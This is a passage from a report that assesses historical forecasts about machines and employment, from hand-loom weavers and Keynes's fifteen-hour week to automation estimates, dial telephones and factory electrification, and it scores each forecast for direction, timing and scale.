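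| Early 1830s | About 250,000 | 75d (1830) | At least 100,000 (1833) |

After allowing for prices, weavers' pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee of 1835 reported that a weaver's weekly income would have bought 281 pounds of provisions in 1797–1804, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Weavers were asking Parliament for help at the time, so some witnesses may have exaggerated, but the Hammonds found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers.

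Cotton grew from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% thirty years later, but workers in cotton factories shared little of the gain. Their weekly wage was 121d in 1806 and 124d in 1820, a fall of about 10% after inflation.

Estimates of the growth in real wages across the whole economy from 1770 to 1833 range from 8% to 40%, and even the highest is only about half a percent a year. The economic historian Robert Allen, whose price index Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, called the decades when output per worker grew faster than wages "Engels' pause". By his figures and Charles Feinstein's, real wages did not depart from their earlier trend until well into the 1830s.

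Acemoglu and Johnson explain the delay partly by the difference between average productivity, which is output per worker, and marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. Employers' demand for labour depends on marginal productivity, and a machine that takes over a task can lower it while raising the average. Spinning machines did not have this effect because they created more work in weaving. By the time power looms replaced weavers, factories had already mechanised spinning, and few other industries were growing fast enough to employ them.

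Acemoglu and Johnson also give a political explanation for why wages lagged behind output. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. They think wages began to rise with output when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and when unions and a wider vote let workers claim a share.

Most economic historians agree that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s, although disease and overcrowding in the cities may have worsened until the 1850s. Cotton factory workers gained later, and their real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850. Power-loom factories hired mainly women and children, so many weavers' children probably went to work in the industry that had ruined their fathers. Wage records are organized by trade, not by family, so we can't tell from them how the weavers' grandchildren fared. In an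 1885 article, which he reprinted in the 1892 preface to his book, Engels wrote that factory hands were "undoubtedly better off than before 1848" and credited legal limits on their hours. He thought most other workers were as poor as ever.

### How much of the weavers' loss came from machines

Much of the fall in hand-loom weavers' wages came before there were many power looms, though people often blame the power loom for the weavers' ruin. In 1813 Britain had 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand-loom weavers. By the mid-1820s a power loom did the work of about seven and a half hand looms. The looms of 1813 were slower, but even at the later speed they would have matched the output of only 18,000 weavers, or 8% of those at work.

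Hand weavers' wages fell from 240d to 99d by 1820, and a rough estimate from Acemoglu and Johnson's figures suggests that about half of that drop had happened by 1815. They put the average wage for all cotton workers in 1815 at 150d. If about 110,000 factory workers earned 120d, then some 200,000 weavers must have earned about 165d. By 1820 there were 14,150 power looms, enough at mid-1820s speeds to replace 106,000 hand weavers, so they could have contributed substantially to the second half of the fall. Power looms therefore explain at most about half of the loss up to 1820, and probably much less.

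A rival explanation for the collapse in weavers' pay is that there were too many weavers. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes how high pay in the boom drew so many farm labourers into weaving that farmers near Bolton had to raise wages to keep their men. The newcomers were used to earning less and accepted lower rates. Small producers with little capital also sold cloth below cost, which pushed regular manufacturers to cut wages. This explanation fits the figures well, since the number of weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 while their pay collapsed. If machines had been taking their work, one would expect the number of weavers to have fallen.

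In 1808, after Parliament rejected a bill to guarantee them a minimum wage, the weavers of Royton, near Manchester, issued a handbill that instead blamed their falling pay on the war, which had cut off their markets. Binfield likewise counts trade bans and high food prices as causes of the Luddite riots, and thinks that machines were not the major threat. But the war cannot fully explain the fall in pay, which continued for years after the peace of 1815. Peace may itself have lowered pay for a while. Ricardo pointed out in his chapter that when a war ends, the men it employed compete for other work and push wages down.

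Neither explanation rules out machinery as a cause. Spinning machines produced the cheap yarn that made weaving boom, so without them far fewer people would have been weavers when the glut came. After 1820 the power loom is the most likely cause, as the number of power looms rose about sevenfold by 1833 and weavers' pay fell by another quarter. Some weavers stayed because they valued working at home and at their own pace, but until the 1820s most had few other jobs to go to.

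### Scoring the critics and the enthusiasts

The petitioners of 1786 were wrong about depopulation, as Leeds grew from 53,000 people in 1801 to 123,000 in 1831. They were right that a worker who changed trades might lose the new one to a machine too. Spinners who became weavers in the 1780s, or their children, lost their living again within about thirty years. The petitioners had feared this would happen sooner, within one apprenticeship. The Nottingham knitters were wrong about lace, which later employed thousands of people on new machines.

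In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Engels correctly forecast the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 and the crisis of 1847. The People's Charter failed in 1848, though several of its demands became law over the next forty years. The next great crisis came in 1857, and the revolution he forecast never happened. In 1892 he wrote that he had deliberately left his prophecies in the book, and that it was remarkable how many had proved right. He counted American competition among them, though he admitted it had taken longer than he forecast. He judged himself too generously, because the revolution was the book's main forecast.

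The enthusiasts were right that machines would expand trade, and Ure was right that there would be no revolution. The Old Weaver was right that cheap cloth would keep more weavers at work, at least until 1820, but wrong to suggest they would have nothing to complain about. The Leeds merchants did not expect cloth dressing to lose work, and allowed only for a scarcity "for a Time". By 1812 the croppers were desperate enough to break shearing frames, though the war had hurt their trade too. Across the whole economy, Acemoglu and Johnson quote three historians who write that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to catch up with productivity.

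The share of correct forecasts on either side would mean little, because these are texts that historians thought worth reprinting, not a systematic sample. Ricardo made both kinds of forecast, so the table counts his 1819 view with the enthusiasts and his 1821 chapter with the critics. The chapter gives no date or size for the effects it predicts, so those cannot be scored.

| | Critics | Enthusiasts |
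|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right that whole trades would lose their living; wrong about depopulation, the loss of trade and revolution | Right about trade, total employment in cotton and eventual wages; wrong about the pay of displaced workers |
| Timing | Too early on the second machine, American competition and the Charter; right on the crisis of 1847 | Wrong: the merchants' temporary scarcity became decades of low or stagnant pay |
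| Scale | Too low for the trades, since the petitioners counted 8,000 people and hand spinning alone had employed over a million; far too high for the country | About right for the growth of trade, though they gave no figures; far too low for the harm |

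## Machines and mass unemployment, 1930 to the 2010s

The hand spinners and weavers lost their trades while total employment in their country kept growing. Twentieth-century critics went further and claimed that machines would soon leave the whole economy short of work, a prospect some enthusiasts welcomed. Several of them gave dates, most of which have passed or soon will.

### Keynes on income and hours

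In the slump of 1930, the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* of a "new disease" he called technological unemployment, meaning that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He expected it to pass, and predicted that in a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be between four and eight times as high, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought people would then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

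Keynes assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. Both assumptions were wrong, but his income forecast has already come true, with four years left. Output per person is roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six or seven times in the United States.

The forecast about hours has failed. Workers in both countries still average more than 30 hours a week, about twice the fifteen he expected. The forecast was plausible at the time. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) notes that the working week in American manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. At that pace it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015 and 21 by 2030. Hours kept falling, but too slowly to meet the forecast. The average worker in the industrial West worked about 2,950 hours a year in 1870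 and 1,500 in 1998, compared with the 780 a year that a fifteen-hour week would require.

Keynes misjudged what people would do with higher incomes. The average worker today could earn a 1930 living standard in well under fifteen hours a week, but very few people want to live that way. Keynes had divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because we want to be ahead of them. He granted that the relative needs might be insatiable, but based his forecast on the absolute ones being satisfied. He also made little allowance for products that did not exist yet.

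Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts most of the blame on inequality. Keynes's forecast of average income came out right, but the income of a typical family has grown much more slowly, so most people have not felt rich enough to work less. Inequality must be part of the reason, but if it were the main one, the people whose incomes grew most should have cut their hours most, and in the United States the opposite happened. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates that people who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and college graduates less than one. Keynes had taken the idle rich of his day as the "advance guard" of the new leisure, but their successors work some of the longest hours.

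Some of the missing leisure also came outside the working week. A Project Syndicate commentary on the essay mentions longer holidays, and people now start work later in life and spend more years retired. The rise in retirement had begun before Keynes wrote. Between 1880 and 1920, the share of American men aged 65 to 69 in the labour force fell from 87% to 79%, while the share among men in their early forties barely changed.

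Keynes also made a rarely quoted forecast that, within his own lifetime, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He died in 1946, before this happened. But American farm productivity grew by 5.7% a year after the war, fast enough to quadruple output per hour in 25 years. Manufacturing productivity grew by 2.6% a year, a rate at which quadrupling takes 54 years.

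He was right that the unemployment of the 1930s would pass, though it took a decade and the Second World War. Others at the time thought that machines had made it permanent. Ewan Clague, an American labour economist who later ran the government's Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote in 1935 that industry would go on displacing workers faster than it took them back. By 1953 US unemployment was 2.9%.

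### The automation debate of the 1960s

American unemployment crept up again after the Korean war, just as computers reached factories and offices. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, activists and writers that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a memorandum on "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. The committee believed it could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour.

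The signatories based their case on recent figures. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, well above the usual rate, while unemployment had not dropped below 5.5%. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". The signatories concluded that a permanent jobless class was forming. They wrote that if computers spread through the service industries as many experts expected, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs "in coming years". They urged the government to guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they worked.

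Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM. By the time the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), unemployment had fallen to 4.0%. The commissioners wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and rejected the idea that paid work was becoming obsolete.

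Their argument rested on a sum. If each hour of work yields more, and more people want jobs, then output has to grow fast enough to employ them all, less an allowance for shorter hours:

growth needed = productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours

The commissioners expected that the economy would have to grow about 4.3% a year just to stop unemployment from rising. It had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long. In the late 1950s it grew only 2.4% a year, and the commissioners calculated that another 0.4 percentage points would have prevented the rise in unemployment that had caused alarm. They blamed the government for failing to keep up demand, and cited the 1964 tax cuts as proof that it could.

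The Vietnam war complicates that proof. The Ad Hoc Committee had said that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, and the commissioners admitted that the war was reducing it. A defender of the memorandum could therefore argue that the 1960s never tested it. But private employers added nearly ten million jobs between 1964 and 1970, and job growth continued for decades after the troops came home. There were 69 million jobs when the committee wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), counted 170 million in 2024, including some people's second jobs.

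The share of adults in work also rose, from about 56% in 1964 to 60% in 2024. The rise came from women, far more of whom took paid jobs, while the share of men with one fell from about 77% to 65%. Longer schooling, longer retirement and an older population explain only part of the fall among men.

The commission itself forecast that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. About 86 million did, and the gain was around nine-tenths of the one forecast. But the projection assumed 3% unemployment, and the rate averaged 8.5% in the recession of 1975. The commissioners had said in advance that any such rise would be the fault of policy. Machines are a poor explanation for it, since mass automation should have sped up productivity growth, which had slowed by then.

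### Leontief's horses and Rifkin's 2%

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers with farm horses. Tractors had first reduced the role of horses and then ended it, and he expected new machines to do the same to human labour.

The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything should do the work at which they are least bad. Mokyr and colleagues rely on it when they say that most people will still have useful tasks in an economy full of robots. But the principle guarantees only that there is something useful to do, not that it pays a living wage. Horses had a comparative advantage in something too, and farmers got rid of them because the work they could still do no longer paid for their hay. The better evidence against Leontief is that employment has risen in the forty years since he wrote, but he gave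 no date, so this shows only that his forecast has not come true so far.

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American social critic Jeremy Rifkin compared the new technology to a deadly epidemic. Mokyr and colleagues report that he also cited with approval a union leader's forecast that, within thirty years, as little as 2% of the world's labour force would be able to make all the goods that anyone wanted.

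That forecast was for 2025. Farming alone still employs about a quarter of the world's workers. Even in the United States, which is highly mechanised and imports many of its goods, production and farm occupations make up about 6% of jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rifkin correctly predicted that the share of people making goods would keep falling, as it had for generations, but he was wrong to think that the end of factory work meant the end of work. Most people in rich countries already worked in services in 1995.

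### What the 47% meant

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of being automated by computers. People have wrongly quoted the figure as a forecast of unemployment ever since.

Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, using the US Department of Labor's job descriptions. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether the best equipment of the day could do the whole job in 70 of the occupations. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those judgments from nine ratings of how much an occupation needs skills that machines lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others, and applied it to all 702. They classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high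 risk, and these employed 47% of American workers in 2010.

The estimate was therefore a set of expert judgements about 70 occupations, extended by statistics to the other 632. It concerned what machines could do, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many of the jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and customers, or how many new jobs might appear. In this report's terms, the estimate was closer to a device forecast than an effect forecast.

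Treating all jobs in an occupation as the same probably raised the estimate. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD in 2016, using individual workers' reports of what they did, the American figure fell to 9%. People with the same job title do different things, and most do some work that is hard to automate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of truck drivers. Some estimates of jobs at risk from driverless trucks count three million people, but only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks, and not all of those drive the long highway routes that best suit the technology.

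To check what had happened to jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022 collected the occupations that writers on automation most often named as doomed. It compared their growth in 1999–2009 with that in 2008–18 and with its own projections to 2029, and found little sign that job losses in these occupations had sped up. Frey and Osborne had complained that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology, which is fair, but the complaint does not apply to the employment figures up to 2018.

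This check is limited because the list came from many authors, so it tests their favourite examples rather than the 702 probabilities. Also, 2018 was only five years after the estimate, which runs to about 2033. The Bureau now expects office and administrative support to lose 762,000 jobs between 2024 and 2034, a fall of 3.9%, and sales to lose 298,000, or 2%. Frey and Osborne put most office work in their high-risk group, so they may well prove right about the direction. Recent AI systems may also support their view of what machines could do. But the expected loss of office jobs is much smaller than most people took the 47% figure to mean.

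### What happened to the telephone operators

Totals like these can stay healthy while some people do badly, and data that follow individuals are rare. Such data exist for telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Around 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, replaced operators with dial telephones in more than half of its network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced what happened to these operators in *Answering the Call of Automation*.

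Cities converted to dial at different times, which gave Feigenbaum and Gross a natural experiment. Big cities tended to convert first, but otherwise the timing depended a good deal on chance and local managers. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared young women's work before and after in more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940.

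They also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees that descendants had put together on a genealogy website. Women of the period are otherwise hard to trace because most changed their names when they married. This gave them 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not converted, and with other working women of the same age, race and marital status from the same neighbourhood.

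After a conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Yet the next young women to enter the labour market were as likely to have jobs as earlier entrants had been. More of them became typists and secretaries, or served food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell. Many of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

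The women who already worked at the switchboards did worse. Ten years later they were less likely than the comparison women to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce. These losses would not have been visible in the employment rate for young women, which remained normal in converted cities.

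There are limits to how far the study generalizes. The researchers could follow fewer than one operator in five, though they weighted the sample to make it representative. The job made up only about 2% of young women's employment, so we can't infer from the study how a city would cope if it lost a quarter of its jobs at once. The recovery also depended on the rest of the economy. In cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and where the Depression had cut demand, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the new openings.

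The case also shows how slow automation can be, even when the machine works. Inventors had a mechanical switch in the early 1890s, but AT&T did not convert its last exchange until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in a separate paper that the company had organized almost everything else it did around the operators, so it had to change the business before it could remove them. The telephone industry employed about 182,000 operators in 1930, more than in 1920, although nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. A forecast in 1895 that the switch would end the occupation would have seemed wrong for decades before proving right.

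### The score

Mokyr and colleagues judge that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were "by and large, wrong". They add the caveat, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, about how long wages took to catch up in the Industrial Revolution. They also think that the next transition will hurt some workers badly enough to need public money. Their general verdict holds up well for the twentieth century, but they are harsh on Ricardo, whom they call "terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labour, although they report in the same article that he expected it to recover.

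| Forecast | Due | Direction | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes: living standards four to eight times higher | 2030 | Right | Right, a little early | Right |
| Keynes: a fifteen-hour week | 2030 | Right, since hours fell | Wrong | Wrong: hours are about double |
| Ad Hoc Committee: no significant growth in private jobs | "Coming years", from 1964 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Commission: 18.3 million more people in work | 1975 | Right | Right | About nine-tenths of the gain, with far more unemployment than it assumed |
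| Leontief: workers go the way of horses | No date | Wrong so far | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Rifkin: 2% of workers make all the goods | 2025 | Right that the share would fall | Wrong | Wrong by a wide margin |
| Frey and Osborne: machines could do 47% of jobs | About 2023 to 2033 | Open | Open | Open |

Anyone who had simply predicted in 1964 or 1995 that employment would keep rising would have been more accurate than every critic in the table whose forecast date has passed. That is a poor result for the critics, even though the table lists famous forecasts and is not a fair sample.

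Critics were better at forecasting who would be harmed than how many jobs there would be. Clague, who was very wrong in 1935 about the number of jobs, also wrote that the surplus of older workers would disappear in time through "age and death". This was nearly right in the cities with dial telephones, where the younger women found other work but many of the older operators never did.

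## Electricity in factories and homes

Electricity ran the dial exchanges that replaced telephone operators, and most of the machines that alarmed critics in the 1930s and 1960s. In its early decades it drew far more promises than warnings, so its history mainly shows how well enthusiasts forecast. Several of the people who made the biggest promises sold electrical goods. Thomas Edison's companies opened the first central stations in London and New York in 1882, selling current to many customers.

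### What the enthusiasts promised

Edison promised an end to household drudgery. *Edison's Speculations on the Future*, from the Thomas A. Edison Papers, quotes a 1912 interview in which he said the housewife of the future would be "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic laborer". Much of women's energy, he said, would then go into "broader, more constructive fields". He gave no date. In *Marvels of To-morrow*, a 1926 newspaper article, Leonard expected "press-the-button" houses by 1950.

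The second promise was a shorter working day. According to the headline of *Edison Praises Machines* (1914), a New York Times interview, Edison said that machines shorten hours. Newshub (2023) quotes a 1923 report that Charles Steinmetz, a leading engineer at General Electric, expected people to work no more than four hours a day within a century, "owing to the work of electricity". Gizmodo's *Work Days of Two Hours (1923)* reports that the engineer Walter Polakov forecast a two-hour day the same year. Some people worried that such forecasts might come true. An article that may be partly a joke, reprinted by the NZ Herald, complains that a four-hour workday would leave only a sixth of the day "to hustle" and predicts a workers' revolution.

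Steinmetz was much better at forecasting devices. Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2021) recounts that in 1921 he described a thermostat that would heat and cool a house to a set temperature. In a 1923 interview, Papers Past's *What the Next Century May See*, he predicted that generating stations would be linked across the whole country. Both came about well within the century he allowed, though he doubted that television would ever be practical.

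The third promise was that industry would return to small towns. Henry Ford wanted to move manufacturing out of the cities so that farm families could earn wages in winter. American Heritage quotes him as saying, "With one foot on the land and one foot in industry, America is safe!" The writer Lewis Mumford gave the general argument in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). Steam engines worked best when they were large and close to coal, so workers had crowded into industrial cities. Electric motors work well at any size, and wires can carry power into the countryside, so small plants could compete again. Mumford also worried that owners would use the new power to carry on as before.

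### Forty years from power station to productivity

In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economist Paul David used electricity to explain how a technology can spread for decades before it does much for productivity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

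The reason is how factories distributed power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' writings of the time to reconstruct the change. Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were working. Managers had to set machines in rows along the shafts, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

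At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. The switch helped factories that needed little power or could bring it by wire from a distant river, but it did not change the work on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off an idle department, and they typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

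The large gain came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group, and in the 1890s most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines. But it let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. They could also run cranes overhead where the belts had been, light the room properly, and extend the building while production continued. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, summarised reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

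Most factories did not make this change until the 1920s. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old plants that still worked, which owners could not profitably scrap. Devine adds that toolmakers were slow to design machines around motors, and that cheap power from utilities came late. Factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they were buying electricity for 57% of it.

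| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 27% |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Electricity explains only part of the last figure. David and Wright note that mass immigration from Europe stopped after 1914. Real hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

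Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) also question how much of the delay came from slow reorganisation. In *Powering Up Productivity*, they compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in the industries that used a lot of power was already growing faster by 1900. They conclude that gains came quickly where power was cheap, but were slow to appear nationally because most places lacked cheap power. When they compared industries without regard to location, they found the same long lag as David.

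Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina support the same conclusion. Only 5% of the state's textile mills used electricity in 1905, but 83% did in 1926, and the mills that switched raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to switch, and so were those owned by corporations, which could probably raise the money more easily. Both accounts could be partly right. Either way, the opening of power stations in 1882 was a poor guide to when the benefits would arrive.

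Engineers who forecast electricity's effects on factories did well. In 1900 a trade journal editor quoted by Tesla Universe thought electricity would probably replace steam entirely within several hundred miles of water power. Within twenty years electric motors were driving most factory machinery, though steam turbines generated much of the current. In 1904 an engineer named G. S. Dunn felt "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. They eventually did, but more than ten years later than he expected.

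### Why housework took so long to shrink

About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920. By 1930 two thirds did, but only 10% of farms. So the promise of 1912 could not have come true quickly for most women, whatever effect the appliances had.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances saved women less work than people assume, even where women had them. In the early nineteenth century men chopped wood, children carried water, and many families paid someone to help with the washing. Factory goods and household machines replaced much of the work of the husband, the children and the hired help. The housewife did the rest alone, with machines that let her do what had once taken several people. An old Westinghouse advertisement reproduced in Scientific American fits this account. It promised that electricity would help the housewife "to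 do her own washing and ironing" and to manage with less help, "or perhaps none at all". Standards also rose. According to ETHW's *Electricity and the Housewife*, women who had once cleaned their carpets every season now had to do so more often.

The best long-run figures support much of Cowan's argument. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked early time diaries to modern surveys. She estimated that working-age women spent about six hours a week less on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men's time rose by 13 hours a week over the century. The average across the whole population rose slightly.

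Only a third of the fall in women's housework hours had happened by 1965, when nearly every American home had electricity. Most of the rest came as married women took paid jobs, so appliances may have made the change possible without being its main cause. The figure for 1900 is the least certain because the early diaries cover only some kinds of household. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* extends the series to 2023 and adds paid work. In that series, women's paid and unpaid hours combined have exceeded men's throughout.

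Time diaries record hours, however, and an hour with a washing machine is easier than an hour with a tub and a washboard. A New Zealand newspaper columnist who signed as B.E.S. wrote in 1930 that without electricity women would still be bound to "the drudgery of a thousand petty tasks". Edison's promise came true for women who got the appliances if it was about easier work, but it mostly failed for at least fifty years if it was about free time.

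### Shorter days and smaller towns

The four-hour day that Steinmetz forecast for 2023 did not arrive, for much the same reasons that Keynes's fifteen-hour week did not. The journalist Feifer defends Steinmetz by noting that an average British worker's lifetime hours fell from 124,000 in 1856 to 69,000 in 1981. Hours did fall, as Steinmetz forecast, but 1856 was 26 years before the first central station, so electricity may not explain the whole decline.

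Ford tried to make his own forecast come true. He planned small plants in the Michigan countryside from 1916, according to the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, while his River Rouge works in Dearborn became the largest factory in the world. His programme reached nineteen communities, all within sixty miles of his headquarters, and the company sold nearly all the plants after he died in 1947, according to a 2020 talk at the American Historical Association. The plants depended on the system they were supposed to replace, since they made parts for Ford's larger factories, according to The Henry Ford, the museum he founded.

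Mumford's broader forecast was more accurate. After the Second World War, many American manufacturers left crowded city sites for single-storey plants in suburbs and smaller towns. Electric power, lorries and cheap land all made these plants practical, but big companies still owned most of them.

### What the critics warned of

The most urgent warnings concerned electric shock, and the loudest came from Edison. His stations supplied direct current at low voltage, which could not travel far without large losses. His rival George Westinghouse sent alternating current over long distances at high voltage, then used transformers to lower the voltage before it entered a building. The rivalry became known as the war of the currents. In October 1889 a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan saw a lineman, John Feeks, die in the wires above the street. The next month Edison wrote in the *North American Review*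 that he would like to ban alternating current altogether, and that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, homes, shops and offices.

High-voltage current did kill people, and it still does, but cities buried wires, engineers improved insulation, and insurers and governments wrote safety rules. Around 1980, when almost all Americans had alternating current at home, accidents with electric current killed roughly a thousand of them a year, or about one in every 200,000. Edison was right that the current was dangerous, but people learned to manage the danger, which he had thought impossible. Some of the credit belongs to those who took such warnings seriously, so it is unknown how many people careless wiring would have killed.

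In *American Nervousness* (1881), the physician George Beard blamed nervous exhaustion on modern civilisation, especially steam power, the press, the telegraph, the sciences and the mental activity of women. He compared an overtaxed nervous system to an Edison circuit with too many lamps, but he did not count electric light among the main causes, and he treated patients with electric currents. His claim is too vague to test, and doctors later stopped using the diagnosis.

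The critics' best warning was about utility companies. In 1925 Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told the state legislature that if the public did not control electric power, its owners would control the public. Utilities were already merging. Devine describes how Samuel Insull, the president of Commonwealth Edison, combined small companies to build a market big enough for large turbines. David and Wright report that holding companies, which own shares in other companies to control them, ran regional networks that largely escaped regulation by towns. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned industry. Insull's group collapsed that year, and many small investors lost their savings. Congress passed a law in 1935 that broke up most of the others, so we can't know how far Pinchot's fears would otherwise have come true.

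The mergers also made power cheaper by creating larger networks, a benefit Pinchot left out of his warning. David and Wright count cheaper power among the causes of the 1920s boom.

### The effects that few people foresaw

Economists have since measured the effects on work by comparing places that got electricity at different times. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2019) estimate that electrification accounted for about 16% of the fall in farming's share of American jobs between 1910 and 1940, and 28% of the rise in manufacturing's share. According to the 2020 version, electrification raised the share of factory operatives in the average county by 3.5 percentage points and cut the share of farmers by 2.9.

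Factory workers did not share the gains from electricity equally. Damron found that factories with electricity paid higher average wages, but the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell. Gray (2013) found in *Taking technology to task* that electrification raised demand for clerical and planning skills and reduced demand for dexterous manual work in the middle of the pay scale. Fiszbein and colleagues also found fewer skilled craftsmen and more low-skilled workers. They think electricity created more jobs than it destroyed overall, though employment grew only in local industries where firms were small.

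Women's work and schooling changed too. In *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, Vidart compared places and generations and found that electricity raised the return on education for younger women. Damron summarises the result as more skilled women in paid work, because skills paid better. Fiszbein and colleagues see no such effect within manufacturing and suggest that the new jobs for women may have been in services. Edison had forecast that women would move into broader fields because electricity would save them time at home, but much of the reason seems to have been that it created attractive jobs outside the home.

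Few critics foresaw any of this, probably in part because electricity threatened no single trade in the way the shearing frame threatened the croppers. Motors went into machines that workers already used, and the craftsmen who lost out were scattered across many industries. The effects were also much harder to see than a lineman's death above a Manhattan street, because they depended on new factory layouts that most engineers of the 1890s had not imagined.

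### The score

| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enthusiasts** | | | |
| Edison: the end of household drudgery | Right | No date, but two thirds of the fall in women's hours came after 1965 | Far too high for hours; closer for physical effort |
| Steinmetz: a four-hour day by 2023 | Right, since hours fell | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ford and Mumford: industry returns to small towns | Partly right | No date | Too high |
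| Engineers: electric motors replace steam in factories and raise output | Right | Roughly right in 1900; more than ten years early on small machines | Right |
| **Critics** | | | |
| Edison: alternating current will kill people even if cities bury the wires | Right | Right | Far too high |
| Beard: modern life exhausts the nerves | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Pinchot: utility owners gain too much power | Right | Right, within seven years | Unknown, because Congress acted |

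## Television

Television, unlike electricity, had many critics as well as many enthusiasts. It also spread much faster. About one American family in ten had a set in the late 1940s and about nine in ten by 1961, according to WNYC's *50th anniversary of wasteland speech*. Its staggered arrival gave researchers several natural experiments.

### The promises and the warnings

At the New York World's Fair in 1939, David Sarnoff, the president of RCA, described television as an art that "shines like a torch of hope in the troubled world" (quoted in Time's *Father Of Broadcasting David Sarnoff*). RCA was about to start selling television sets. It later reprinted the speech in *Pioneering in Television* (1946), a collection of company statements.

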